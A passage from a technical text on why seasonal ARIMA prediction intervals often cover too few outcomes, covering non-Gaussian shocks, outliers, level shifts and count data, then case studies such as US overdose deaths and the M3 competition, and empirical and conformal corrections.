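The recipe's example uses monthly temperatures in central England from 1900 to 1999. In the fitted model, the variance depends only on the calendar month, so the simulation can ignore the latest residuals. The coefficients imply a standard deviation of about 1.9°C for January's shock and 1.1°C for July's. The shocks follow Student's $t$, and the fitted $\sigma$ refers to a $t$ distribution rescaled to variance 1. But the example draws from R's ordinary $t$ distribution, whose variance is larger. With five degrees of freedom, this mistake would make the simulated standard deviation 29% too large.

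### Heavy tails and skewness

Shocks can be independent and have constant variance without being Gaussian. The main departures are heavy tails and skew. Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom is symmetric but produces many small shocks and a few very large ones. The exponential distribution, shifted to have mean zero, is strongly skewed, with a long upper tail and no shock more than one standard deviation below the mean. The table shows the one-step-ahead coverage of Gaussian intervals computed with the correct variance.

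| Nominal level | Coverage, Student's $t$ | Coverage, exponential | Exponential outcomes below | Exponential outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| 80% | 89% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 95% | 96% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 0% | 3% |

Coverage at the 95% level is almost correct for both distributions. The rare large shocks in a heavy-tailed series raise the variance, so the interval is wider than the many ordinary shocks require. This makes up for the large shocks that fall outside it. The 80% intervals are much too wide, and the 99% intervals are too narrow. Non-normality alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 95% interval that covers only 80% of outcomes.

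Granger proposed publishing 50% intervals because they are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions. Chatfield, who discusses the proposal, considered a 50% chance of a miss undesirable. By the same arithmetic as above, the 50% interval is also worse calibrated than the 95% one for Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom.

Pascual and colleagues found this excess width in simulations of a non-seasonal model. With $t$-distributed shocks, the standard 80% intervals covered 82% of outcomes one step ahead with 25 observations, 84% with 50 and 86% with 100. Coverage rose with the length of the series, probably because a short series often contains no very large shocks, which makes the estimate of $\sigma$ too low. With 100 observations, the standard intervals were 30% wider than the correct ones. Bootstrap intervals, which are built from shocks drawn from the residuals, covered 79.6% and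 were 2% too wide.

When residuals are skewed, the misses shift to one side of the interval. With exponential shocks and 100 observations, the standard 95% intervals in the same study covered 94.4% of outcomes, and the other 5.6% were all above the upper limit.

In *Parametric Modal SARIMA Models with Skewed Distributions* (November 2026), Galarza, Mercado Londoño and Lachos use simulations to extend this to a seasonal model, $(1,1,1)(1,1,1)_{12}$. They drew the shocks from one of three skewed distributions, with between 69% and 86% of shocks above the most likely value. They fitted a Gaussian model and a model with the right kind of skewness, then forecast the differenced series up to twelve months ahead. Because they knew the true process, they could calculate each interval's exact probability of containing the outcome. With 1,000 observations, the Gaussian 95% intervals covered 95.1% to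 95.7% of outcomes on average. At most 1.4% of outcomes fell below the intervals, and 3.5% to 4.7% fell above.

If a shop stocked to the upper limit, demand would exceed supply in as many as 4.7% of months instead of 2.5%, even though the interval's total coverage is slightly too high. Forecasters therefore have to check coverage separately on each side when misses above and below the interval have different costs.

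With 1,000 monthly observations, which is more than 80 years of data, 2.6% of outcomes fell below the skewed model's intervals and 2.5% fell above. With 200 observations and the strongest skewness, the skewed model's intervals covered only 88% to 90% of outcomes, worse than the intervals they were meant to correct, because some fits went to extreme values of the skewness parameter. Galarza and colleagues advise against fitting the full seasonal version to series of about 50 observations.

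The skewed model's point forecast is the mode, the most likely value, instead of the mean. Adding up the most likely shocks does not give the most likely total, so forecasts beyond one step need a correction. Under the strongest skewness, the probability density at the uncorrected twelve-month forecast was only 9% of its maximum, compared with 95% at the ordinary Gaussian forecast.

Both departures matter less at longer horizons, because the forecast error is then a sum of many shocks, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian shape. In the airline model with the rounded coefficients, the skewness of the twelve-month error is 31% of the skewness of a single shock, a ratio given by $\sum\psi_j^3/(\sum\psi_j^2)^{3/2}$. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, falls to 10% of its single-shock value if it is finite. The shape of the shock distribution matters most for next month's interval,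 because the one-month error is a single shock.

Taking logs often removes right-skewness in growing economic series, whose shocks tend to be proportional to the level. If the skewness remains, forecasters can replace the multiplier 1.96 with quantiles of a heavier-tailed distribution, or use the residuals' own quantiles. The residuals' quantiles are imprecise in short series. With 131 residuals, for example, only about three lie beyond each 2.5% limit.

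Analysts usually check for normality with a plot of the ordered residuals against Gaussian quantiles, or with the Jarque–Bera statistic,

$$JB = \frac{n}{6}\left(S^2 + \frac{K^2}{4}\right),$$

where $S$ is the residuals' skewness and $K$ their excess kurtosis. Values above 5.99 reject normality at the 5% level in large samples. Pascual and colleagues analysed a hormone measured every ten minutes in a healthy woman, fitting a model to the first 40 values. The residuals had a skewness of 0.83 and an excess kurtosis of 0.20, which give a statistic of only 4.7. Yet the skewness is more than two standard errors from zero, and it affected the forecasts. The standard 80% intervals contained three of the next eight values, whereas bootstrap intervals of similar length contained five. Eight correlated outcomes prove little, but the case shows how a combined test can pass residuals that a look at the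 skewness would not.

### Outliers

Suppose a strike removes 20% of the passengers in one month, after which traffic returns to normal. This is an additive outlier, because it changes one observation but not the underlying process. On the log scale it is about six times the airline model's $\sigma$ of 3.7%. Differencing spreads it over four values, those for the strike month, the next month, and the same two months a year later.

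If the strike happened in the middle of the twelve-year series, it would raise the estimate of $\sigma$ by about 22%, even if the coefficients didn't change. A nominal 95% interval would then cover about 98% of outcomes. The point forecasts would hardly change, because the strike's effect on them would have faded by the forecast origin. Ledolter, in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, also concluded that outliers well before the forecast origin have little effect on the point forecasts but widen the intervals by inflating the estimate of the innovation variance.

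A strike in the last month of data is far more harmful. With the rounded coefficients, the model carries 60% of the fall forward, so next month's forecast is about 13% too low. That error is 3.6 times $\sigma$, and the 95% interval would contain the outcome only about 8% of the time. The forecast for the same month next year falls by the full 20%.

Repeated outliers also distort the coefficients. Galarza and colleagues added large random errors to 2% of the observations in their simulated series. With 1,000 observations, the Gaussian fit gave an average estimate of about −0.6 for the ordinary moving-average coefficient, whose true value was 0.3. A jump followed by an immediate reversal looks like a temporary shock, so the fitted model treats more of every shock as temporary. The intervals then widen more slowly, but the inflated $\sigma$ makes them wider from the start, so coverage can rise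 or fall. Galarza and colleagues also fitted skewed and heavy-tailed distributions to the contaminated series, but none removed the bias, so they recommend finding and adjusting such outliers before fitting.

The usual adjustment adds a regression variable that equals 1 in the strike month and 0 in all others, which takes that month out of the estimation. Analysts look for residuals more than three or four standard deviations from zero, preferably ones with a known cause. Adjustment does not always help. In *Outliers in Time Series*, a Census Bureau study of sixty monthly series, adjusting the outliers raised the average forecasting error in 13 of the 44 series that had any.

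Removing past outliers also removes them from the forecast distribution. If strikes or data errors affect 2% of months and the model is fitted to cleaned data, even perfect 95% intervals for normal months will cover only about 93% of all months. *A Non-Gaussian Airline Model for Seasonal Adjustment* instead models outliers as a separate non-Gaussian component, which is more realistic if outliers are likely to recur.

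### Level shifts

Suppose an airline closes and passenger numbers fall permanently by 20%. A drop like this in the middle of the data would inflate the estimate of $\sigma$ by about 19%, again with unchanged coefficients. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) found that ignoring such shifts significantly affects the width of the intervals, regardless of when the shifts occur or the type of ARIMA process. A shift can also make a stationary series look as if it needs differencing, and differencing widens the long-range intervals much more.

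If the airline closes just after the forecast origin, the intervals have their usual width but are centred too high. By the formula for biased forecasts, the one-month interval has practically no chance of containing the outcome. Intervals at longer horizons are wider, so the twelve-month interval still covers 23% of outcomes and the 24-month interval 63%.

The airline model adapts quickly at first as new data arrive. Its one-month forecast is too high by the whole shift in the first month, by 40% of it in the second and by 16% in the third. A year after the closure, the forecast is about 9% too low, because part of the first month's error was absorbed into the model's seasonal pattern. This error is 2.4 times $\sigma$, enough to put the outcome outside the interval about two times in three.

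Once the forecaster knows about the shift, adding a regression variable that is 0 before the closure and 1 afterwards removes both the inflated variance and the false seasonal effect. The forecaster cannot do this for a future shift. Chatfield gives the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War as examples of events that suddenly changed many economic series, and quotes Makridakis's view that predicting cyclical turning points is extremely difficult or impossible. The forecaster can widen the intervals to allow for such events, but has to estimate their size and frequency using information from outside the fitted model.

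### Counts near zero

If a shop sells an average of one unit of a spare part a month and sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, the Gaussian 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96, even though sales cannot be negative. The interval contains the outcomes 0, 1 and 2, which have a total probability of 92%, and every miss is above the upper limit. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the negative values but does not change the coverage. Taking logs is not an option because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

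Low counts also bring back the problem of changing variance, since a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. If the part sells an average of one unit a month in winter and nine in summer, the standard deviations are 1 and 3, as in the earlier example. The pooled interval covers 99.9% of winter outcomes and 87% of summer ones.

*A performance analysis of prediction intervals for count time series* (Homburg, Weiß and colleagues, 2021) compared Gaussian intervals with intervals from count models in a large simulation study, and the Gaussian intervals performed considerably worse. Trends, excess zeros and a variance larger than the mean all affected performance. The paper's applications included a hospital's demand for blood bags.

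The remedy is a model designed for counts. The R package described in *Modeling count time series following generalized linear models* fits models in which the expected count depends on past counts and past expected counts, much as in seasonal ARIMA. The counts follow either a Poisson distribution or a negative binomial, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. The interval limits are whole numbers, so coverage usually cannot be exactly 95%. For example, for the spare part with a mean of one, the range from 0 to 3 covers 98%.

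### What residual tests cannot establish

Residuals can pass every test even when the long-range intervals are badly wrong, because the tests examine only one-step errors. The tests do little to distinguish a random walk from a stationary model with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.95, although the two models give very different five-year intervals. Choosing between them requires a longer history or knowledge of the series, such as whether anything pulls it back to a stable level.

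The residuals may also pass only because the series is short, as with the autocorrelation of 0.2 in 60 observations. A single large outlier can also hide autocorrelation, because it inflates the sum of squares in the denominator of each autocorrelation. If the shocks have infinite variance, the tests' usual reference distributions can be misleading even in fairly long series. *Portmanteau Tests for ARMA Models with Infinite Variance* (2016) therefore recommends finding the critical values by simulation.

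Rejections are hard to interpret when software forecasts thousands of series. At the rate in the simulations above, a four-lag Ljung–Box test would flag 208 of 1,000 correctly specified monthly series with 500 observations each. Refitting the flagged series with extra terms would add estimation error without correcting anything. It is more useful to rank the series by the size of the fault and its likely effect on coverage, and check the worst first.

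## How far do the intervals fall short on real series?

The shortfall on real series ranges from a few percentage points to more than forty. *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* (Krishna, Charpignon and Majumder, 2025) reports an extreme case. Nominal 95% intervals from a seasonal ARIMA model fitted to monthly US overdose deaths from 2015 to 2018 covered 53.65% of outcomes in 2019. Intervals from an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, covered 96.67%. The LSTM's point forecasts were also more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 293 deaths a month, against 402 for seasonal ARIMA, when about 6,300 people a month were dying.

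### How the overdose study made its intervals

The data are national counts of deaths involving opioids, stimulants, benzodiazepines or alcohol, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Krishna and colleagues used 48 months to fit the models and the 12 months of 2019 to choose between versions. They then refitted the chosen versions to all five years and projected deaths for 2020 to 2023.

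For seasonal ARIMA, they tried all 729 combinations of orders from 0 to 2 and kept the model with the smallest squared error in 2019. This was $(1,0,0)(1,1,1)_{12}$, which has one seasonal difference and no ordinary one. They fitted it to the raw counts, without taking logs, and computed its intervals with the standard formula. They report no checks of the residuals for autocorrelation, changing variance or outliers.

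The shortness of the series explains little of the shortfall. Seasonal differencing leaves 36 values for estimating three coefficients. By the rule for estimation error given earlier, a nominal 95% interval would then cover about 93% of outcomes one month ahead.

Krishna and colleagues built the LSTM's intervals differently. They took the 95th percentile of the absolute errors in its 2019 forecasts, then added it to and subtracted it from each forecast. They measured coverage on the same 2019 data, so the intervals would cover about 95% of those months almost by construction, regardless of the model's accuracy. The seasonal ARIMA intervals would also have covered about 95% if their width had been set from that model's own 2019 errors. Comparing 96.67% with 53.65% is therefore not a fair test of the two models, although 53.65% is still a poor result for the standard formula.

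The 53.65% coverage for seasonal ARIMA is also strange, because coverage over 12 test months can be 50% (6 months) or 58.3% (7 months) but nothing in between. The LSTM's 96.67% can be an average, since Krishna and colleagues trained the network 30 times from different random starts, and some runs could have covered 11 months and others 12. Seasonal ARIMA gave identical errors in every run, so averaging over runs cannot produce 53.65%, and the paper does not explain the figure.

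Suppose the intervals actually covered 7 of the 12 months. If the months were independent, correct 95% intervals would miss five or more about once in 5,000 such tests. But all twelve forecasts start from December 2018, so one unexpected change in the trend could account for all five misses.

### Too narrow, or too low?

Under the coverage formula for biased forecasts, coverage would fall to 53.65% if the standard deviation of the true errors were about 2.7 times the model's value, or if that value were right but the forecasts were biased by about 1.9 standard deviations. Krishna and colleagues favour bias as the explanation, attributing the poor coverage to a linear trend that could not follow the acceleration in deaths in late 2019.

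Their error figures support a version of this. The mean absolute error in 2019 was 304 deaths, so the average bias was at most 304. Even if it was that large, with every forecast too low, a root mean squared error of 402 means that the errors had a standard deviation of 263 around their average. The bias was therefore at most 1.2 standard deviations, which is too small for a steady bias to explain the whole shortfall. A bias that grew during the year could explain it, because small errors in spring and large ones in autumn count partly as spread.

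The model's form makes such a drift likely. The paper lists no constant, and without one, a model with one seasonal difference projects yearly growth that fades away. The yearly growth in deaths was instead increasing. Signed monthly errors would show whether the forecasts drifted, but the paper gives only averages.

The mean absolute error for 2020 to 2023 was 2,146 deaths a month, or about 103,000 over the 48 months. Deaths exceeded the forecasts by the same total, so practically every forecast must have been too low. This is to be expected, since the forecasts assumed no pandemic.

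### What narrow intervals do to excess deaths

Excess deaths are observed deaths minus the number expected without the pandemic, which here is the model's point forecast. For 2020 to 2023, the estimates were about 74,000 excess deaths with the LSTM, 103,000 with seasonal ARIMA and up to 143,000 with a Transformer, another kind of neural network. These estimates differ only because the point forecasts differ, since the calculation does not use the width of the intervals.

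A month above the upper limit counts as evidence of extra deaths, so an interval that is too narrow makes ordinary forecast errors look like effects of the pandemic. If the true errors were 2.7 times as spread out as assumed, about three months of an uneventful year would lie above the upper limit. With a bias of 1.9 standard deviations, five or six months would.

Coverage during the pandemic cannot show which model has the better intervals, because the intervals are for deaths without COVID-19, which nobody observed. Actual deaths fell inside seasonal ARIMA's intervals in 23 of the 48 months (47.9%) and inside the LSTM's in 33 (68.8%). Krishna and colleagues present this as better calibration for the LSTM, but they also treat the months outside the intervals as detected excess deaths, which would mean the LSTM detected excess deaths in fewer months.

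The 68.8% is also hard to reconcile with the published method, which gives the LSTM the same margin at every horizon. The 2019 errors imply that this margin was not much above 750 deaths, but the LSTM's forecasts for 2020 to 2023 missed by an average of 1,540 deaths a month. Given the reported spread of those misses, a margin that small should have covered fewer than half of the months. A figure caption in the paper describes intervals that widen with the horizon, so the 68.8% may come from a different calculation.

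In an alternative split, with models trained on 2010 to 2017 and projecting 2019 to 2023, seasonal ARIMA had slightly smaller point errors than the LSTM but much lower coverage (27% against 52%). The projection period again combines one ordinary year with four affected by the pandemic.

In an earlier study, *Excess Fatal Overdoses in the United States During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chandra, Therriault and colleagues (2024) used seasonal ARIMA models to estimate 25,668 excess overdose deaths between March 2020 and August 2021, with a 95% interval from 2,811 to 48,524. An interval 13% wider would have included zero, so even a modest error in width could change the conclusion. Krishna and colleagues regard the range as too wide to be of practical use, but if their own finding about 2019 also applies here, it should have been wider still.

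Whether there is an excess can also depend on the choice of limit. *Forecasted and Observed Drug Overdose Deaths in the US* compared 72,643 overdose deaths in the last 43 weeks of 2020 with an ARIMA forecast of 65,042. Deaths were 12% above the forecast but 663 below the upper prediction limit of 73,306.

Wider intervals would not help if the assumed trend is wrong. *Estimating the uncertain effect of the COVID pandemic on drug overdoses* tests the trend assumption by moving the pandemic's start earlier or later than March 2020 and predicting deaths from the data before each placebo date. If the pandemic had caused a jump, the gap between actual and predicted deaths should have changed around the real date. It did not, and for later dates it generally became negative. Deaths may therefore have been accelerating already, in which case comparing them with a forecast that missed the acceleration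 would attribute that acceleration to the pandemic.

### COVID-19 admissions in England

Intervals from a non-seasonal ARIMA model also did badly in a much larger test. In *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022) forecast daily admissions for up to 129 NHS Trusts, each a small group of hospitals. They forecast up to 14 days ahead from 30 dates between October 2020 and April 2021, and fitted every model to the latest six weeks of data.

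Their ARIMA model was a regression of admissions on local COVID-19 cases seven days earlier, with ARIMA errors. It had no day-of-the-week term because the team had judged beforehand that weekly patterns were inconsistent across Trusts. At every horizon it had the worst coverage of the five methods. It also had the narrowest forecasts. At 14 days, the weighted average width of its 50% and 90% intervals was about a third of that for a baseline that repeated the last value, with intervals that widened like a random walk's.

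Meakin and colleagues think one likely reason is that they fed the model only the median forecast of future cases and ignored the uncertainty around it. That can explain the shortfall in the second week but not the first. Forecasts up to seven days ahead use only cases that have already happened, yet the model's coverage was the worst there too. Meakin and colleagues also suggest that the link between cases and admissions may have changed, for example as the ages of infected people changed. Six weeks of data give little basis for estimating how much that link can vary.

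In a second experiment, the models used the true future cases instead of forecast cases. The ARIMA model's 14-day forecasts beat the baseline on 26 of the 30 dates, up from 22. For forecasts made on 13 December 2020, as the Alpha variant began to spread, the model's interval score fell by 26%. It still lost to the baseline on some dates, which suggests that the case forecasts were not the only source of error.

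Despite its poor coverage, the ARIMA model had a better relative interval score than the baseline at seven days (1.05 against 1.26). Its intervals were narrow enough, and close enough to the outcomes, to make up for the extra misses.

Some of the time-series intervals in this study were wide enough. An average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the baseline, using only past admissions, had 50% intervals that covered 53% of outcomes at seven days and 54% at 14. The average of all three main methods had intervals that were too narrow at 14 days, when its 50% intervals covered 46% of outcomes and its 90% intervals covered 76%.

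### Flu visits in Calgary

In a study of a children's hospital in Calgary, the intervals left out uncertainty about the seasonal pattern. Novaes de Amorim, Deardon and Saini (2021), in *A stacked ensemble method for forecasting influenza-like illness visit volumes*, forecast weekly emergency visits one to four weeks ahead. They removed the seasonality with STL, a smoothing method that splits a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder. They then fitted a non-seasonal ARIMA$(2,0,1)$ model to what was left and added the seasonal pattern back to the forecasts.

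ARIMA's nominal 90% intervals one week ahead had the lowest coverage among the six methods compared. Regression, a random forest and two combinations of models all had coverage slightly above 90%. Novaes de Amorim and colleagues suggest that the ARIMA intervals were too narrow because they were calculated as if the seasonal pattern were known, but the researchers did not test this.

A rough calculation makes the explanation plausible. A weekly pattern has 52 seasonal values, and the study had about six years of data, or about six observations for each value. By the earlier rule, estimation error alone would lower the coverage of a 90% interval to about 83%. Smoothing across neighbouring weeks would reduce the loss, but flu epidemics that peak earlier or later than usual would increase it, because a fixed calendar pattern puts the peak in the same weeks every winter.

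A seasonal ARIMA model, by contrast, has no table of seasonal values to estimate, and its formula includes future changes in the seasonal pattern through the psi weights. The Calgary result therefore applies more to the common practice of fitting ARIMA to seasonally adjusted data than to seasonal ARIMA itself.

The test also differed from real forecasting because the researchers held out one flu season at a time and trained the models on all the others, including later ones. A real forecaster would have had less data, and the intervals might have done worse.

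### The M3 competition

The 3,003 series in the M3 forecasting competition, mostly from business and economics, provide a broader test. In *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) ran AutoARIMA on all of them as a comparison for their own method. They report the share of outcomes that fell below certain forecast quantiles. The coverage of the 90% interval is the share below the 95% quantile minus the share below the 5% quantile, and the 99% and 1% quantiles give the coverage of the 98% interval in the same way.

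| Series | Number | Steps ahead | AutoARIMA, 90% interval | AutoARIMA, 98% interval | Exponential smoothing, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1,428 | 1–18 | 86.4% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| Quarterly | 756 | 1–8 | 75.7% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| Yearly | 645 | 1–6 | 73.1% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| Other | 174 | 1–8 | 90.0% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| All | 3,003 | | 83.4% | 92.4% | 85.4% |

Only the monthly and quarterly rows are relevant to seasonal models, because the yearly and other series have no seasonality. AutoARIMA could choose seasonal terms for the monthly and quarterly series, but the results do not separate the series where it did from those where it did not.

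For monthly series the shortfall is mild. The misses are split fairly evenly, with 5.9% of outcomes below the interval and 7.6% above. By the formula for biased forecasts, this corresponds to almost no bias and errors about 1.1 times as spread out as assumed. The 98% intervals would then cover 96.5% of outcomes, but they covered 94.7%. Large misses were therefore more common than they would be if every interval were about 10% too narrow. Probably some series had intervals that were far too narrow, while most were nearly right.

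The quarterly intervals were much worse. Outcomes fell below them 14.9% of the time and above them 9.4%, which corresponds to errors 1.4 times as spread out as the model assumed and forecasts that were slightly too high. Shorter histories are a likely cause. The quarterly series have 24 to 72 observations, compared with 66 to 144 for the monthly ones, so AutoARIMA had less data for choosing the differencing and estimating any trend.

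Interpolating between the 90% and 98% results suggests that 95% intervals would have covered about 91% of monthly outcomes and 82% of quarterly ones. Both figures are far above the 54% in the overdose study.

A more widely quoted range, 71% to 87% coverage for nominal 95% intervals, is for exponential smoothing, not ARIMA. Rob Hyndman gave it in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, citing tests on held-out data from a paper he published in 2002. He attributes the shortfall to sources of uncertainty that the usual formulas omit, and expects almost all time-series intervals to be too narrow for this reason. Intervals were also too narrow in the M3 results, but coverage differed between methods, so the range for exponential smoothing cannot be applied to ARIMA. On quarterly series, AutoARIMA's 90% intervals covered nearly six percentage points less than those from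 exponential smoothing. Its interval score was 12% worse on quarterly series and 7% worse on monthly series.

Hyndman's post includes an example that helps to explain the quarterly result. In a random walk with drift, the forecaster has to estimate the average change per step, and any error in that estimate adds up with each step. With $n$ observations, the forecast variance $h$ steps ahead is

$$\sigma^2 h\left(1 + \frac{h}{n-1}\right),$$

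where the second term in the bracket comes from the error in the drift. R's general ARIMA function leaves this term out, while its random-walk function includes it. In his example, with 50 observations and a horizon of 40, including it makes the interval 35% wider. Without it, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 85% of outcomes at that horizon.

With 40 quarters of history, the same term widens the interval for eight quarters ahead by only 10%. The quarterly M3 intervals needed to be about 40% wider, so errors in the drift can explain only part of the shortfall. Wrong choices of model and changes in the series after the forecast origin probably explain much of the rest.

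### Small test sets

Several health studies from 2026 report interval coverage from too few outcomes to support a firm conclusion. In *Benchmarking Statistical, Machine Learning, and Exploratory Deep Learning Models*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly averages of three eye measurements at a Beijing hospital, using several models that included a seasonal ARIMA, $(1,0,0)(1,0,0)_{12}$ with a constant. The ARIMA's 95% intervals three months ahead covered 75% of outcomes for the height of the tear film along the lower eyelid.

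Coverage of 75% means that 6 of 8 outcomes fell inside the interval. A correct interval would miss two or more of eight independent outcomes about 6% of the time, and the study had nine combinations of measurement and horizon in which this could happen. The result is compatible with true coverage anywhere from 35% to 97%. A non-seasonal ARIMA model and a straight line also covered 75%, so the two misses may reflect unusual months more than a flaw in any one model. Li and colleagues sensibly decline to treat the figures as evidence of calibration.

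Perfect coverage in a small test is weak evidence of good calibration. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of multiple predictive models constructed for budesonide nebulized formulation requirements*, forecast a children's hospital's monthly use of an inhaled drug. Their best model's 80% intervals contained 10 of 12 test months and its 95% intervals contained all 12, and they call the intervals well calibrated. But intervals with only 80% true coverage would still contain all 12 months about 7% of the time. The researchers also chose this model, a hybrid of a statistical method and boosted decision trees, because it had the smallest percentage error of 14 models in those same 12 months. In an earlier validation year, its average error was 124%.

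Chen and colleagues also computed intervals for seasonal ARIMA, but they do not report the coverage in the main text. In their validation results, the "ARIMA" and "SARIMA" entries for models fitted to 24 months of data had identical errors to the last decimal. The automatic search had evidently found no seasonal terms, as in the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues. A result listed under seasonal ARIMA can therefore come from a model with no seasonal part.

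With few outcomes, it helps to look at the size of the errors as well as the number of misses. *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Hypertension Prevalence and Mean Total Cholesterol in Chinese Men* (Lai, Subhan and colleagues, 2026) reports enough to do this for annual, and so non-seasonal, ARIMA models. Dividing the average width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the model's assumed standard deviation, which can be compared with the root mean squared error. The ratio of the two should be 1.

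| Series | Years ahead | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Actual error ÷ assumed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 1 | 9 of 9 | 0.6 |
| Hypertension | 2 | 8 of 8 | 0.7 |
| Hypertension | 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 |
| Cholesterol | 1 | 12 of 18 | 1.9 |
| Cholesterol | 2 | 9 of 17 | 2.3 |

The hypertension intervals had 100% coverage at all three horizons, but they were too wide at one and two years and probably too narrow at five, since the 80% intervals there contained only two of the five outcomes. The cholesterol intervals were far too narrow by both measures, and six misses in 18 would be very unlikely if the intervals were correct.

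The cholesterol model had the most accurate point forecasts of all 19 specifications at both horizons, with errors of less than a thousandth of a unit one year ahead. But its data are unusual because the annual values are smooth estimates from a statistical model rather than separate surveys. Intervals for ordinary, noisier health data could behave quite differently.

### What the designs can show

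These studies support different kinds of conclusions. The M3 results show how AutoARIMA's intervals perform on average across many series, but not which series have badly wrong intervals. Each series also has only one forecast origin, and many of the economic series would have been affected by the same booms and recessions. The English study covers many places and 30 origins, so it can show that a failure persisted for months, but all of its forecasts concern one epidemic. The overdose study shows only that a seasonal ARIMA model failed badly in one year.

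None of these studies separates the causes cleanly. To do that for a seasonal model, researchers would need to forecast from many origins, report the signed errors at each horizon and check the residuals of each fit. They could then measure how much of the shortfall remained when the intervals allowed for estimation error. They have little reason to do this for a baseline. Most of these studies used ARIMA as a comparison for another method or as part of a combination, and a more careful choice of differencing or a log transformation might have improved its intervals.

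The direction of the error also varies. In Sabashvili's benchmark of monthly sales, ARIMA intervals reached 90% coverage, and in a comparison on six other datasets they were too wide.

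## Can past forecast errors correct the intervals?

Past forecast errors can correct the average width of the intervals if the forecaster has enough of them and future errors resemble them. The forecaster keeps the seasonal ARIMA point forecast but bases the margin around it on the model's errors on data not used to fit it, instead of on $z\,\sigma_h$. These errors reflect the effects of wrong orders, poorly estimated coefficients and non-Gaussian shocks. But in a large 2026 benchmark of ARIMA forecasts, the best method of this kind ranked only one place above the ordinary Gaussian intervals, and three others gave intervals that covered too little.

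### Empirical intervals

The simplest version goes back to Williams and Goodman's 1971 study of telephone lines. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, describe the procedure, which for monthly data could run as follows:

1. Run a rolling-origin evaluation twelve months ahead, fitting the model each time to a window of fixed length, such as 60 months.
2. Collect the errors separately for each horizon.
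3. For an 80% interval, add the 10% and 90% quantiles of the errors at that horizon to the new point forecast.

A second version replaces the quantiles with the mean of the errors plus or minus 1.28 times their standard deviation. Both versions move the interval up if past forecasts were usually too low, which the standard formula cannot do.

Lee and Scholtes prove that if the series is stationary, average coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of errors grows, even when the forecasting model is wrong. The model must be estimated on a window of fixed length, because a growing window mixes errors from poorly and well estimated models. They advise differencing the series and removing seasonality first. A seasonal ARIMA model with fixed orders already does this, since its forecast errors depend only on the differenced series.

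They tested the second version on simulated series of 120 observations, using windows of 30. The table gives the coverage of nominal 80% intervals.

| True process | Fitted model | Formula, 1 step | Empirical, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Empirical, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 0.85 | Correct form | 79% | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| Autoregressive, 0.85 | Random walk | 80% | 80% | 92% | 77% |
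| Random walk | One autoregressive term | 78% | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| Autoregressive, 0.85 | Correct form, forecasts shifted by $\sigma$ | 59% | 79% | 69% | 75% |

Empirical intervals were no better than the formula's when the model was correct. They helped most when the forecasts were biased or the differencing was wrong. Lee and Scholtes found the same with nine monthly series of inflation-adjusted exchange rates, which economists disagree about whether to treat as returning to a stable level. Whether the forecasts came from an autoregression or a random walk hardly affected the coverage of the empirical intervals, but it heavily affected the coverage of the formula's intervals.

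Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead. Seasonal models probably need more, because a 30-month window contains only two and a half yearly cycles.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the same idea into an exact guarantee for small samples, but only for data whose order does not matter. The basic version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

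1. Divide the history into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Fit the model to the training part.
3. Forecast the calibration part and sort the $n$ absolute errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and extend the interval by that amount on either side of the new forecast.

Suppose an airline has 19 one-month errors, measured as percentages of the forecast, and the three largest are 5.1%, 6.2% and 8.0%. For a 90% interval, the margin is the 18th smallest error, 6.2%, because $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. Around the invented July forecast of 647,000 passengers, the interval runs from about 607,000 to 687,000. A 95% interval uses the 19th error, 8.0%, and runs from about 595,000 to 699,000. With fewer than 19 errors, the position for a 95% interval would be beyond the end of the list, so the interval would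 be infinite.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains the guarantee with a ranking argument. The argument assumes that the 19 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90%. This works for any forecasting model and any shape of error distribution.

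The 90% coverage is an average over the calibration samples the forecaster might have had. The true coverage of a particular interval varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for 19 independent errors and 3 points for 100.

Time series usually violate exchangeability because the order of the errors carries information. Large errors tend to follow large errors, and passenger errors grow with traffic unless the forecaster measures them as percentages or on the log scale. Twelve-month errors from neighbouring origins are also strongly correlated. Plain split conformal prediction never updates its list of errors. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) found that the method's intervals covered far too little on hourly solar radiation in Atlanta, and attributes this to the lack of updating.

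### Calibrating each horizon

The smallest change is to roll the forecast origin forward and keep a separate list of errors for each horizon. Each new outcome adds an error to every list, and the oldest errors drop out. The width of a twelve-month interval then comes from twelve-month errors. Apart from the rounding rule, this multi-step split conformal method is almost the same as Lee and Scholtes's empirical intervals.

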